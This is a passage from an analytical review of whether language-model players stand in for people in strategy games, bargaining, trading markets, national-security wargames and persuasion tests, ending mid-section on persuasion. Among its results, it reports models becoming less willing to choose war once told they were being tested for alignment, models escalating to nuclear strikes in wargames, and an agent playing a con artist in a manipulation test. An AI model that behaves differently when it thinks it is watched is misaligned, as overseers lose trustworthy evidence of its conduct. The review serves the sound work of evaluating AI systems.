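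Some tests of strategic skill have no human opponents. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition that included a three-battlefield version of Colonel Blotto, in which 47 AI agents played 1,491 games in the final stage. The rating system updates an agent's estimated skill after each game according to how surprising the result was, given the players' ratings. About 8.5% of the Blotto games ended because an agent submitted an invalid move. A high rating means that an agent did well against the other entrants, some of which lost games through invalid moves, but it does not show how well the agent would do against people.

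### Human opponents change too

Replacing one group of people with another does not always change which strategy is best. In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, the same allocation (2, 31, 31, 31, 23, 2) won among both the students and the newspaper readers, and four allocations ranked in the top ten of both groups. The groups played under the same rules, and neither had seen the other's results.

People's play can change considerably once they have seen what won before. R-bloggers' *Who Survives Riddler Nation?* analyses two rounds of a puzzle contest in which readers divided 100 soldiers among ten castles of different values. The first round's results were public before the second, and many players seem to have chosen allocations to beat the earlier winners. Some second-round entries would have won 1,238 of 1,349 matches against the first round's entries, but none of them were among the second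 round's leaders. Even a test against real people can become outdated if the target population learns from earlier results.

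## Bargaining and trading: concessions, fairness and missing bubbles

Bargainers see each offer as it comes and can refuse it, unlike players in the Colonel Blotto tournaments, who committed to a plan in secret and could not react to a rival's. An agent's score therefore depends on how much its counterparts ask for, how quickly they concede, and how bad an offer must be before they walk out.

A negotiator's reservation price is the worst price they would accept rather than walk away. If a seller will take no less than $225,000 for a house and a buyer will pay no more than $235,000, the range between those limits is the zone of possible agreement. At $230,000, each side does $5,000 better than its limit. An anchor is an early number, often the opening offer, that pulls later offers towards it. A concession is a move from one's previous offer towards the other side's position.

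### Similar gains from different offers

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 Americans trade coloured chips in groups of three. Games had two, three or four colours, and each player began with ten chips of each. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value between 10 cents and $1 for every other colour, so two players could often both gain from a swap. Players took turns proposing to swap some chips of one colour for some of another, and the other two accepted or refused. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade. After nine proposals, each player's score was the increase in the value of their chips.

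The researchers then replayed the same games with groups of language models and with groups of Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs that used the trades other players accepted or refused to estimate how much those players valued their chips, then proposed the trade with the highest expected profit.

In the three-colour game, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across the three versions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45% and the Bayesian agents achieved 74 to 80%.

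People and GPT-4o reached similar total gains in different ways. People mostly asked for about as many chips as they offered, and their counterparts often refused. The models tended to offer more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other models usually accepted. Many of the models' proposals would have lost them money. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused, but still gained the most.

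The total doesn't show these differences because the price of a trade cancels out when the gains are added. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 90 cents to Ben, a green chip is worth 50 cents to each of them, and Ann gives Ben five blue chips for y green ones. Ann gains 0.50y − 1.00 dollars and Ben gains 4.50 − 0.50y dollars, so together they gain $3.50 whatever y is.

| Green chips for Ann's five blue ones | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Total |
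|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.00 | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| 5 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $3.50 |
| 8 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 |

The total measures how well chips reach the players who value them most, but an agent's own score also depends on which player concedes more. In Ben's place, an agent would earn $3.50 from a counterpart that asked for only two green chips, but $2.00 from one that swapped one for one. People and models played differently in the study, but each group contained only one kind of player, so the results do not directly measure a score gap.

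Giving way also meant that the models often committed chips early and couldn't take a better trade later. In an example from the study, a player gains $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. The next proposal, ten for ten, would have been worth $2.00, but the player has only one red chip left.

Qian and colleagues interpret people's even swaps as a sign of fairness norms. Some participants said they wanted to be fair, but twice as many answers mentioned maximising profit (112) as collaboration (56). An even swap is also a sensible guess for someone who doesn't know the other players' values, because a chip of a private colour is worth 55 cents on average, almost the same as a green one. Refusing a profitable offer is better evidence of fairness, because the person who refuses gives up money.

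### House prices and fixed habits

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people and models in a house sale with limits of $225,000 and $235,000 and an asking price of $240,000. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment. For each of four small OpenAI models, the researchers ran 100 negotiations between two copies of the model.

| Negotiators | Median price, free conversation | Median price, numbers only |
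|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |

People typically split the gain equally, while sellers played by GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically gave all of it to the buyer. Shah and colleagues say that these two models drifted to $225,000 whatever their role. Both roles necessarily ended at the same price because the same model was on both sides of every sale, but a price of $225,000 does mean that the seller's instructions to get a good price had little effect. Some sellers told the buyer their limit early, against their instructions. A buying agent would need no skill to take the whole $10,000 from such a seller.

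The researchers also measured when negotiators made their concessions. They fitted each side's offers with the curve

y = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where y is the offer in round x. Offers on this curve start out steady, move fastest in the middle and then level off. The total movement is 2b, and a larger a makes it more sudden. The fast part lasts about 1.32/|a| rounds, so in a negotiation of T rounds the measure of rigidity is

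1 − 1.32 / (|a|T).

A value near 1 means that a negotiator made their concessions in one short burst and otherwise held firm. Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.58 as a seller but only 0.008 as a buyer, which Shah and colleagues take as a sign of over-compliance. The prices don't fit that interpretation, because these buyers typically paid the lowest price a seller could accept. A buyer who concedes steadily in tiny amounts can score near 0 and still be very hard to bargain with, because the measure describes the timing of concessions and not their size.

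The researchers also ran six scenarios, only with models, in which one or both sides had a good or bad alternative to the deal and more or less time pressure. In free conversation with details of the house and its neighbours, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's stayed at or close to $235,000. With o4-mini, the price was high, at $235,000, both when the buyer was strong and when the seller was weak, although bargaining power would predict a low price in both cases. The property details affected GPT-4.1-mini's prices more than bargaining power did. Removing them lowered its median from $230,000–$234,000 to $225,000 in every scenario.

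An agent that knew how to use a strong position could not show that skill against counterparts like these. It might also look better or worse than it is for reasons unrelated to skill. As a buyer, for example, it could earn $10,000 from a seller that always settled at $225,000 and nothing from one that held out for $235,000.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who knows the other side's priorities can make minor concessions and demand something valuable in return. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this. Copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, interior and warranty. Each side had its own weights for these terms. On the study's scale, 0 is the point at which a party would walk away and 1 is its ideal deal.

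When the researchers gave the seller a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13% to 22%. The averages probably cover only completed deals. If failures count as zero, the buyer's score stays at about 0.56 and the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

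In their written reasoning, the sellers often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but they then moved towards what the buyer wanted without asking for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different options for a term, such as the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior received almost the same price as those who didn't. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

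Requiring both sides to name a concession and a demand before every offer did not make the deals more efficient. Among informed pairs, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the stronger models had used what they learned about an opponent to win. Using such knowledge in bargaining, over several rounds of give and take, seems harder.

The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have used the information better, and opening offers influence people too. Still, test designers who tell a simulated seller what the agent wants, hoping to make the seller tougher, may instead make it more accommodating.

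### When people bargain with machines

People sometimes give up money to punish an offer they consider unfair. In an experiment reported by the news site TechRound, participants could accept 10 cents or reject it and get nothing. When the offer came from a person, 37.5% accepted, compared with 49.2% when it supposedly came from an AI. Participants were therefore less likely to reject the money when they thought no person was being greedy.

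Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, in *Ultimatum Bargaining*, found less of a difference. Their participants generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people or maximised its earnings, but they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. An agent that bargains for a company or a customer may therefore get different responses from one that doesn't seem to represent anyone.

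Results from longer negotiations are just as mixed. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang had people exchange offers in real time, over up to three stages, with either another person or a GPT-based agent. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) lists this study among those that found important differences between bargaining with people and with AI. It places Qian and colleagues' chip game among those that found strong similarities, although the similar totals in that game came from very different offers.

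Several studies concern supply chains, where a supplier and a retailer negotiate a wholesale price and an order quantity. In an experiment by Chen and Huang, people played the retailers and models played the suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that the model suppliers reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but behaved stably only when their instructions specified a minimum profit.

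*Talking terms* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared bargaining between pairs of models with earlier results from pairs of people. Mecalux's *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, a company article that quotes the researchers, describes eight groups, each with three models acting as suppliers and three as retailers. The models bargained much as people had but were more likely to reach a deal, which can make a supply chain more efficient but leave one side with a worse share.

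Liang and Xu ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between models, and 98.9% ended in agreement. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, but the strongest models never did. People also reach agreement at high rates in such experiments, so frequent deals alone don't show that models are unrealistic. The agreement rate is also a weak measure of skill. In *TERMS Bench*, which uses programmed counterparts, leading models nearly always closed a deal but differed in how much of the gain they captured.

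The division of the gain depended heavily on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Against the other companies' best models, the strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, while Google's strongest kept 48%. A buying agent could therefore seem to capture almost three-quarters of the gain or only about half, depending on which company's model played the seller.

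### An aggressive opening offer

An invented example shows how an accommodating seller can reverse the ranking of two agents. Both want to buy the house described earlier, and each would pay up to $235,000. The simulated seller always agrees to the midpoint between the agent's opening offer and the asking price of $240,000, if that is at least $225,000. The moderate agent opens at $220,000, pays $230,000 and gains $5,000. The aggressive agent opens at $212,000, pays $226,000 and gains $9,000.

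Real sellers who stay at the table also settle at the midpoint, but a share w of them break off talks when they hear $212,000. None of them object to $220,000. The aggressive agent's average gain is then

$9,000 × (1 − w),

which is less than $5,000 whenever w is above 4/9, or about 44%. If 60% of sellers leave, it gains $3,600 on average. It wins the simulated test by $4,000 but loses by $1,400 with people, and its score is inflated by $5,400. The moderate agent's score is exactly right in both cases.

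In the 10-cent experiment, 62.5% of participants refused the offer from a person and 50.8% refused the one from a supposed AI. Both figures are above 44%, but refusing 10 cents costs almost nothing, and a homeowner has much more to lose. A designer would need to measure how often real sellers leave. An agent that haggles with simulated suppliers to stock a simulated shop could learn the same bad habit.

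### A market where people produce bubbles

In a laboratory market, researchers can set the rules so that everyone can calculate an asset's fundamental value. Any price far from that value is then clearly a mispricing. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compares people with six language models in such a market.

Each trader begins with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 periods, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average dividend is 0.7, so the fundamental value is

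0.7 / 0.05 = 14.

At this price, a share earns an average of 5% per period, the same as cash. Since the buyback price is also 14, the value stays constant throughout. A trader who pays 30 can profit only by selling to someone else before the end.

People often pay such prices anyway. Across 19 markets with about 18 people each, the average price was 31.3 and the highest was 102. Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each model, with 20 copies in each. The average price was 14.7 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14.9 with GPT-4o. xAI's Grok-2 had the highest average, 18.2, and its markets produced small bubbles. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 13.4, slightly below the fundamental value. Prices in the model markets never rose above 22.

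The instructions told each model that it was a subject in an experiment and that other traders might not always make the best decisions. They did not ask it to trade as a typical person would. The models could also keep written notes on their strategy, whereas people had 20 seconds to place their orders each period. These conditions may explain some of the difference.

Henning and colleagues also report that the models' strategies varied less than people's, based partly on how similar the models' final portfolios were. That similarity is weaker evidence than the prices. When shares trade near 14, it makes little difference whether a trader holds shares or cash, so even traders with very different strategies will end up with similar amounts.

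### Why bubble trading looks worthless

Suppose an agent buys shares at 14 and sells all of them if the price reaches 31. If it instead never traded, its 100 units of cash would grow to 432. Its four shares would add an average of 186 in dividends and interest on those dividends, plus 56 from the buyback, for a total of about 674.

Now suppose the agent buys seven shares at 14 in the first period, giving it eleven. In a human market, the price reaches 31 with 15 periods left. The agent sells every share for 17 more than its fundamental value, and the extra cash earns interest until the end. Its additional profit is

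11 × 17 × 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 389,

and it finishes with about 1,063.

Among the models, the price never reaches 31, so the agent keeps its shares until the buyback and finishes with about 674, as if it had never traded. The simulated test would therefore understate the agent's score by the 389 units that the strategy adds with people. The agent would also gain nothing in a human market that never reached 31, so its average advantage over many markets would be smaller.

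Traders can gain little from skill in a market where models price the asset correctly. When Henning and colleagues put all six models into the same markets, the models' average final portfolios ranged only from 669 to 690, close to the 674 that a trader could expect from doing nothing. One of these three mixed markets produced a noticeable bubble, but its peak was lower than is usual in markets of people.

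### Newer models bring some bubbles back

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 other models and found that some produce large bubbles. They recreated a different experiment, in which six participants forecast a price for 50 periods instead of trading. The average forecast for the next period determines the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05.

The fundamental value is 60, because the price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a wrong forecast turns out nearly right when everyone shares it. Participants earn up to 1,300 points per period for accurate forecasts and nothing if they miss by more than 7. They know the interest rate and average dividend but not the formula for the price.

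Five of the six human groups produced bubbles. Among the models, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Ai2's OLMO-Think did so in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, stayed at or very near 60. The other seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

Missing bubbles are therefore a feature of particular models and markets, not of language models in general. The two studies had no models in common, and their markets work differently, so it isn't clear how much each difference contributes to the contrast. In the forecasting market, for example, nobody can profit by selling overpriced shares, and such selling might otherwise hold the price down.

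More capable models didn't consistently behave more like people. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a bubble requires a model that can extrapolate a trend but doesn't simply calculate the fundamental value. Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they switched off its reasoning, while some of the most advanced models found the right price too reliably for bubbles to form.

The mix of participants also matters. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs of a market with six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. The researchers also placed one Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Gemini first forecast 60, then began predicting the others' forecasts. It averaged 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen models. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously in the same position and earned 320, less than the Qwen models around it.

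A market containing only copies of Gemini 3 Flash would not reveal this ability. Every copy there forecasts 60 and earns the maximum, but a one-line program that always forecasts 60 would earn the same.

Including models that produce bubbles would make the skill visible, but an agent could still learn the wrong timing. Qwen3-14B came close to people on several measures, including the size of its bubbles. Its prices took an average of 6.6 periods to peak and another 8.6 to fall by half. In the human markets, prices took 15.6 periods to peak but only 3.2 to fall by half. If an agent learned from the simulated bubbles that it could wait five periods after the peak before selling, the price in a human market would typically have fallen by more than half by then.

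## Wargames: simulated decision-makers compared with national security experts

In a crisis wargame, people play the leaders or advisers of countries in an invented conflict. They read a briefing, discuss it in teams, choose what to do and then learn how the situation has changed. Governments use such games to plan campaigns, decide which weapons to buy and train officials. The players are usually military officers, intelligence staff, officials and academics. Their time is scarce, so games are expensive and organisers can rarely repeat them, whereas a language model could play the same crisis thousands of times.

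The US military tried using computer models as wargame players long before language models existed. According to historical research cited in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the computers played more "rationally" than people but also used nuclear weapons more often.

Bargaining and trading games end with a sum of money, but many wargames have no agreed score. Researchers therefore compare the choices of simulated and real players, and can only infer how any differences would affect a tested agent's score. Only two of the studies below compare models with people: the one by Lamparth and colleagues, and the newer *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026). In the others, models only play each other or answer questions alone.

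### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

Lamparth and colleagues set their game in 2026, then two years in the future. Small Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and the militia has fired light weapons at an American helicopter. Each team plays senior officials who advise the president, such as the deputy secretaries of defense and state. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

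In the first move, the team recommends when the ships may fire and how to use a new AI-controlled defence system. The researchers varied the system's accuracy and the crew's training. By the second move, the president has used the system regardless of the team's advice, and it has fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. China then either claims control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan, or calls for calm and pulls its boats back. The team can choose any number of responses, from diplomacy and sanctions to an invasion. The two moves have 21 options in all, and there is no correct answer.

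The version published at a 2024 conference compared 107 experts in 21 teams with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An extended version from the same year doubled the number of experts to 214, in 48 teams, and added GPT-4o. The experts and the models played separately.

### One model writes the whole discussion

In each simulated game, a single model wrote the entire team's conversation. The researchers instructed it to help simulate a wargame and to be as accurate as possible about how people would behave. They gave it a description of each player's background, then the same briefing the experts received. In each move, the model wrote a discussion of about 1,050 words among six officials before stating the team's decision. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the set-up.

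Lamparth and colleagues describe these discussions as having a "farcical harmony". The officials each spoke about once, named an option they liked and rarely disagreed. In one discussion written by GPT-4, the deputy secretary of state preferred to hold fire at all costs, but conceded in the same sentence that this might not be practical. The chair then announced a growing consensus on the two options that the first official to answer had suggested. Instructing the players to discuss the options to reach agreement did not help.

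Longer discussions made the models more aggressive. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts, so these two models must have been less aggressive than the experts without discussion. GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. All three models also chose more actions as discussions got longer, which took them further from the experts' average number.

However, the measure of aggression is crude. It subtracts the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones, and 12 of the 14 options in the second move count as aggressive, including defending and collecting intelligence at home. A team that selects more options can therefore get a higher score without being more eager for war.

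### Where the experts and the models agreed

In the published version, GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. In the extended version, the figures were 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The extended version had more experts, which makes real differences easier to detect, so the higher numbers suggest that some of the earlier mismatches were due to chance.

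"About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 expert teams and 80 simulated ones, the margin of error for an action that half of the teams choose is

1.96 × √(0.25/48 + 0.25/80) ≈ 0.18.

The simulated teams could therefore choose such an action 15 percentage points more or less often than the experts and still count as matching them. The tally of matches also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was 23 points more likely than GPT-4 to fire at Chinese vessels and 52 points more likely to call up civilian reserves or start a draft.

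The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and more cautious in others. In the first move, every model was more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new system choose targets while a person decided when to fire, and in the published version GPT-3.5 was more likely to let the system fire automatically. In the second move, every model was more likely than the experts to increase weapons production, but there was no clear overall pattern of escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the study as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the experts, but these results do not support so strong a claim.

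Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 17 points more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, although one of them was to avoid escalation. GPT-4 became 24 points less likely to choose each of two options for holding fire. Both changes may still be consistent with the priorities, because the president put American lives first. All the expert teams received the priorities, so the study can't show whether people would have reacted the same way.

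### Pacifists and sociopaths

Changing how the players were described did not significantly change the decisions of any of the three models in either move. Lamparth and colleagues varied the players' age, gender and professional experience, and also described whole teams as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

With 80 games per version, the study could have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in how often teams chose an action. But a team of pacifists and a team of sociopaths should differ by far more than that. A designer who wrote a cautious leader and a reckless one into these simulations would have seen much the same behavior from both.

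The extended version also has some evidence on whether a team's first move predicts its second. The table shows how often teams were aggressive in the second move, depending on what they did in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 points |
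| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

Early restraint predicted later restraint better among the experts than in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. GPT-4 came close to the experts. The expert figures are imprecise, though, with a confidence interval of 50% to 78% for teams that began with restraint.

### Six newer models and groups of students

Solopova and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. They used four exercises from American universities, about the Middle East, the Arctic, US-China tensions over Taiwan, and a US wildfire. The human players were graduate students in policy and business programmes, not experienced officials. Each group represented a country or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, each from three to six options.

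In the first round, Gemini made the same choice as the students in 54% of decisions and Claude in 53%. Grok 4.1 had the lowest agreement, at 25%. In the second round, agreement fell to 16–33%. A random choice among three to six options would match the students 17–33% of the time, so the models did little or no better than chance at predicting the students' exact choices in that round.

The researchers interpret the fall in agreement in the second round as a sign that models and people update their strategies differently, but their method makes simpler explanations possible. The wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so its absence alone would have lowered the second-round average. The students also discussed the first round's results before continuing, while under the published prompt the model gives both rounds in a single answer. If the researchers used that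 prompt as written, the models chose their second actions without knowing what had happened after the first.

Under the same prompt, the model acts as an intelligence analyst and decides for every country, so it doesn't have to guess an opponent's plans. There is also no measure of how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, so even 54% is hard to judge.

All six models chose more severe actions in the second round. The students also escalated, but more moderately than the models. The models still justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, and rarely in terms of defeating or outmanoeuvring a rival, so a simulated leader's peaceful language poorly predicts how it will act.

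### When models play only each other

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

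The study had no human players, so these figures don't measure how people would act. The rules also favoured escalation, since the side with the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The briefing described one of the leaders as unpredictable and willing to take high risks. People might also have used nuclear weapons more readily than usual under these rules, so the study can't show how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

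The differences between the models are easier to interpret, because they all played under the same rules. In a scenario about protecting an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and displays. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, they reached the threat of a full strategic attack, and the game ended in 16 turns. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one, but each game used a different scenario, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

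*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game. In each period, every player either attacks or does nothing, and any attack ends the game. A player does best by attacking a peaceful opponent, and mutual peace is better than mutual attack. Across four versions of the game, 96.3% of games ended in war with GPT-5, 85% with Gemini, 75% with GPT-5 Mini and 32.5% with Anthropic's Sonnet.

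Sonnet never attacked in the basic version. But when the players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war, regardless of the model. Chupilkin does not treat the models as substitutes for human leaders. As with cooperation in social dilemmas, the choice of model can determine whether a simulated adversary looks peaceful or belligerent.

Even the same model can act more or less aggressively depending on its prompt and settings. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) used a small Mistral model to play eight countries over 14 simulated days. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting reduced its average escalation score by 57%. Making its choice of words less random reduced the score by 48%, but also narrowed the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5. A designer who used this setting to calm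 simulated adversaries would therefore also make them more alike. Without a human comparison, we can't tell whether the lower scores are more realistic.

A single sentence in the prompt can have a similar effect on newer models. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when the models were told at the start of the prompt that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model became less willing. A simulated leader may therefore be unusually restrained simply because the instructions mention that it is being tested.

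### What a tested agent would get credit for

Suppose that an agent under test can threaten its adversary in a crisis. In this invented example, the threat earns 10 points if the adversary backs down and costs 10 points if it escalates, while making no threat earns nothing. If the adversary backs down with probability d, the threat is worth an average of

10d − 10(1 − d) = 20d − 10.

In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. At that rate, the threat loses 5 points on average, so an agent that never makes threats scores higher. If real adversaries backed down 70% of the time, the threat would instead gain 4 points, and the simulation would understate the threatening agent's score by 9 points and reverse the ranking of the two agents. If simulated adversaries backed down 90% of the time and real ones 70%, the simulation would overstate the score by 4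 points. No study here measures how real leaders respond to an AI system's threats, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

Restraint can also look better or worse than it is, depending on which model the opponent is. In the basic version of Chupilkin's attack game, 25 wars had one attacker and 27 had two, for a total of 79 attackers. None was Sonnet, so about two-thirds of the other models' 120 players attacked, nearly all in the first period. An agent that always does nothing would always have peace with Sonnet, but the other models would usually attack it immediately. Against those models, striking first would seem prudent, even if most people would have left the agent alone.

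When simulated leaders ignore their described personalities, an agent gains nothing by adjusting its approach to a cautious or reckless leader, so the test can't measure how well the agent tells its counterparts apart. The coin-tossing responders in the ultimatum game cause the same problem.

### Experts in a game are also stand-ins

The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study are themselves stand-ins for the people who would make decisions in a real crisis. They included academics and former or serving members of the military, the intelligence services and government. They made two decisions, and the first did not affect what happened next. Nobody would die or lose office because of their choices. Real leaders may be more cautious because they are frightened, or more aggressive because they fear looking weak at home.

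The score gap between simulated players and real leaders therefore has two parts. If V is an agent's average score against each group,

V(simulated) − V(leaders) = [V(simulated) − V(experts)] + [V(experts) − V(leaders)].

Comparing a model with experts in a wargame can show how the model differs from the experts, but not how the experts' choices in a game differ from leaders' choices in a crisis. These two differences can cancel. If fear makes leaders more restrained than experts in a game, a model that is also more restrained than the experts might predict the leaders better than one that matches the experts. A model that copied the experts perfectly would still be wrong about leaders wherever people act differently in a game than in a crisis.

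Any claim that a simulated decision-maker is valid should specify whom it stands in for. If the aim is to replace some of the experts in a training exercise, those experts are the target population, and researchers can test the replacement directly. The models that Lamparth and colleagues tested would fail where the exercise depends on real disagreement or on differences between players. If the aim is to learn how an AI system would fare against a head of government, a simulated leader's agreement with experts is only indirect evidence that it can stand in for the real one.

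Researchers have few historical cases for checking the remaining step. Payne notes that nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years and have never been used in a crisis between great powers. That record could mean that leaders are deeply reluctant to use them or that leaders have been lucky. Researchers could compare simulated discussions with records of real deliberations, such as those of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis, which run to about 260,000 words. But a language model's training data probably includes a great deal about that crisis, including how it ended, so a good match might only reflect memorization.

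## Persuasion: whether a simulated listener changes its mind as people do

A persuasion test has an agreed score, unlike most wargames, because the listener either moves towards the agent's position or doesn't. A simulated listener is a language model that starts with an opinion, talks with the agent and then states its opinion again. If that opinion changes for reasons that wouldn't move a person, the agent's score will be wrong.

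### How a test scores persuasion

Some tests use the listener's stated belief. The listener rates its agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the score is

s × (belief after − belief before),

where s is 1 if the agent argued for the claim and −1 if it argued against it. Other tests use what the listener does. In MakeMePay, an OpenAI test, the agent plays a con artist, the simulated target has $100, and the score is the average amount the target hands over. A separate model can also act as a judge and rate the attempt. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, describe a test in which the listener accepts or refuses a request, but only the judge's rating counts towards the score.

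Developers use simulated listeners for the same reasons they use other simulated people, cost and ethics. A review, *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, classifies 30 methods that need no human participants. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models also commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. Some developers test on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends the tests in Google's Gemini 3 Pro safety reports with experiments on participants in the United States, Britain and India.

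### More changes of mind, but smaller ones

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared each simulated listener with the person it simulated. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic traits, personality scores and actual starting opinion.

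On average, the simulated listeners' final opinions were close to those of the people. Only Llama 3.3 70B had a statistically clear bias in one direction, of 0.12 points on a five-point scale. But the models missed individual participants' final opinions by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points. They also changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

This difference can make the same simulated listener look too easy or too hard to persuade, depending on how the test is scored. Suppose 100 people disagree with a claim, and after a conversation 20 of them move two steps, from "disagree" to "agree". In the simulation, 40 of 100 listeners move one step, from "disagree" to "neutral". The average change is 0.4 points in both groups. A test that counts everyone who moved would give the agent 40% in simulation and 20% with people, while a test that counts only those who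 now agree would give it 0% in simulation and 20% with people.

The wording of the question affected some simulated listeners more than it affected people. When Gemini 3 Flash rated the claim that everyone should receive a basic income, its support fell by 0.54 points after it read the comments, but by only 0.05 when it rated the opposite claim. Among people, the falls were 0.43 and 0.36. An agent arguing against a basic income could therefore seem far more persuasive because of the claim the test designer chose.

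The models needed to be given the participants' real starting opinions. When they had to guess these from the participants' other traits, all six produced the wrong mix of opinions, and their final opinions were then biased too. Removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect on the three models that Pohl and colleagues tested this way. A test that gives its simulated listeners an age and an occupation but no measured opinion therefore lacks the information that mattered most.

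Participants also ranked the comments by how convincing they were, and the models' rankings had almost no correlation with those of the people they were playing. But people disagreed so much with one another that another person's ranking might not have been a much better predictor. The models tended to prefer the same comments whichever person they were playing, while people had no such shared favourites. An agent that found those comments would look more skilled at persuasion when tested on the models than when tested on people.

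### Two patterns of human response

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked American participants to state their belief after every message from the agent, OpenAI's GPT-5. They did this because ratings taken only before and after a conversation don't show when the listener's opinion changed. They call their method PersuasionTrace.

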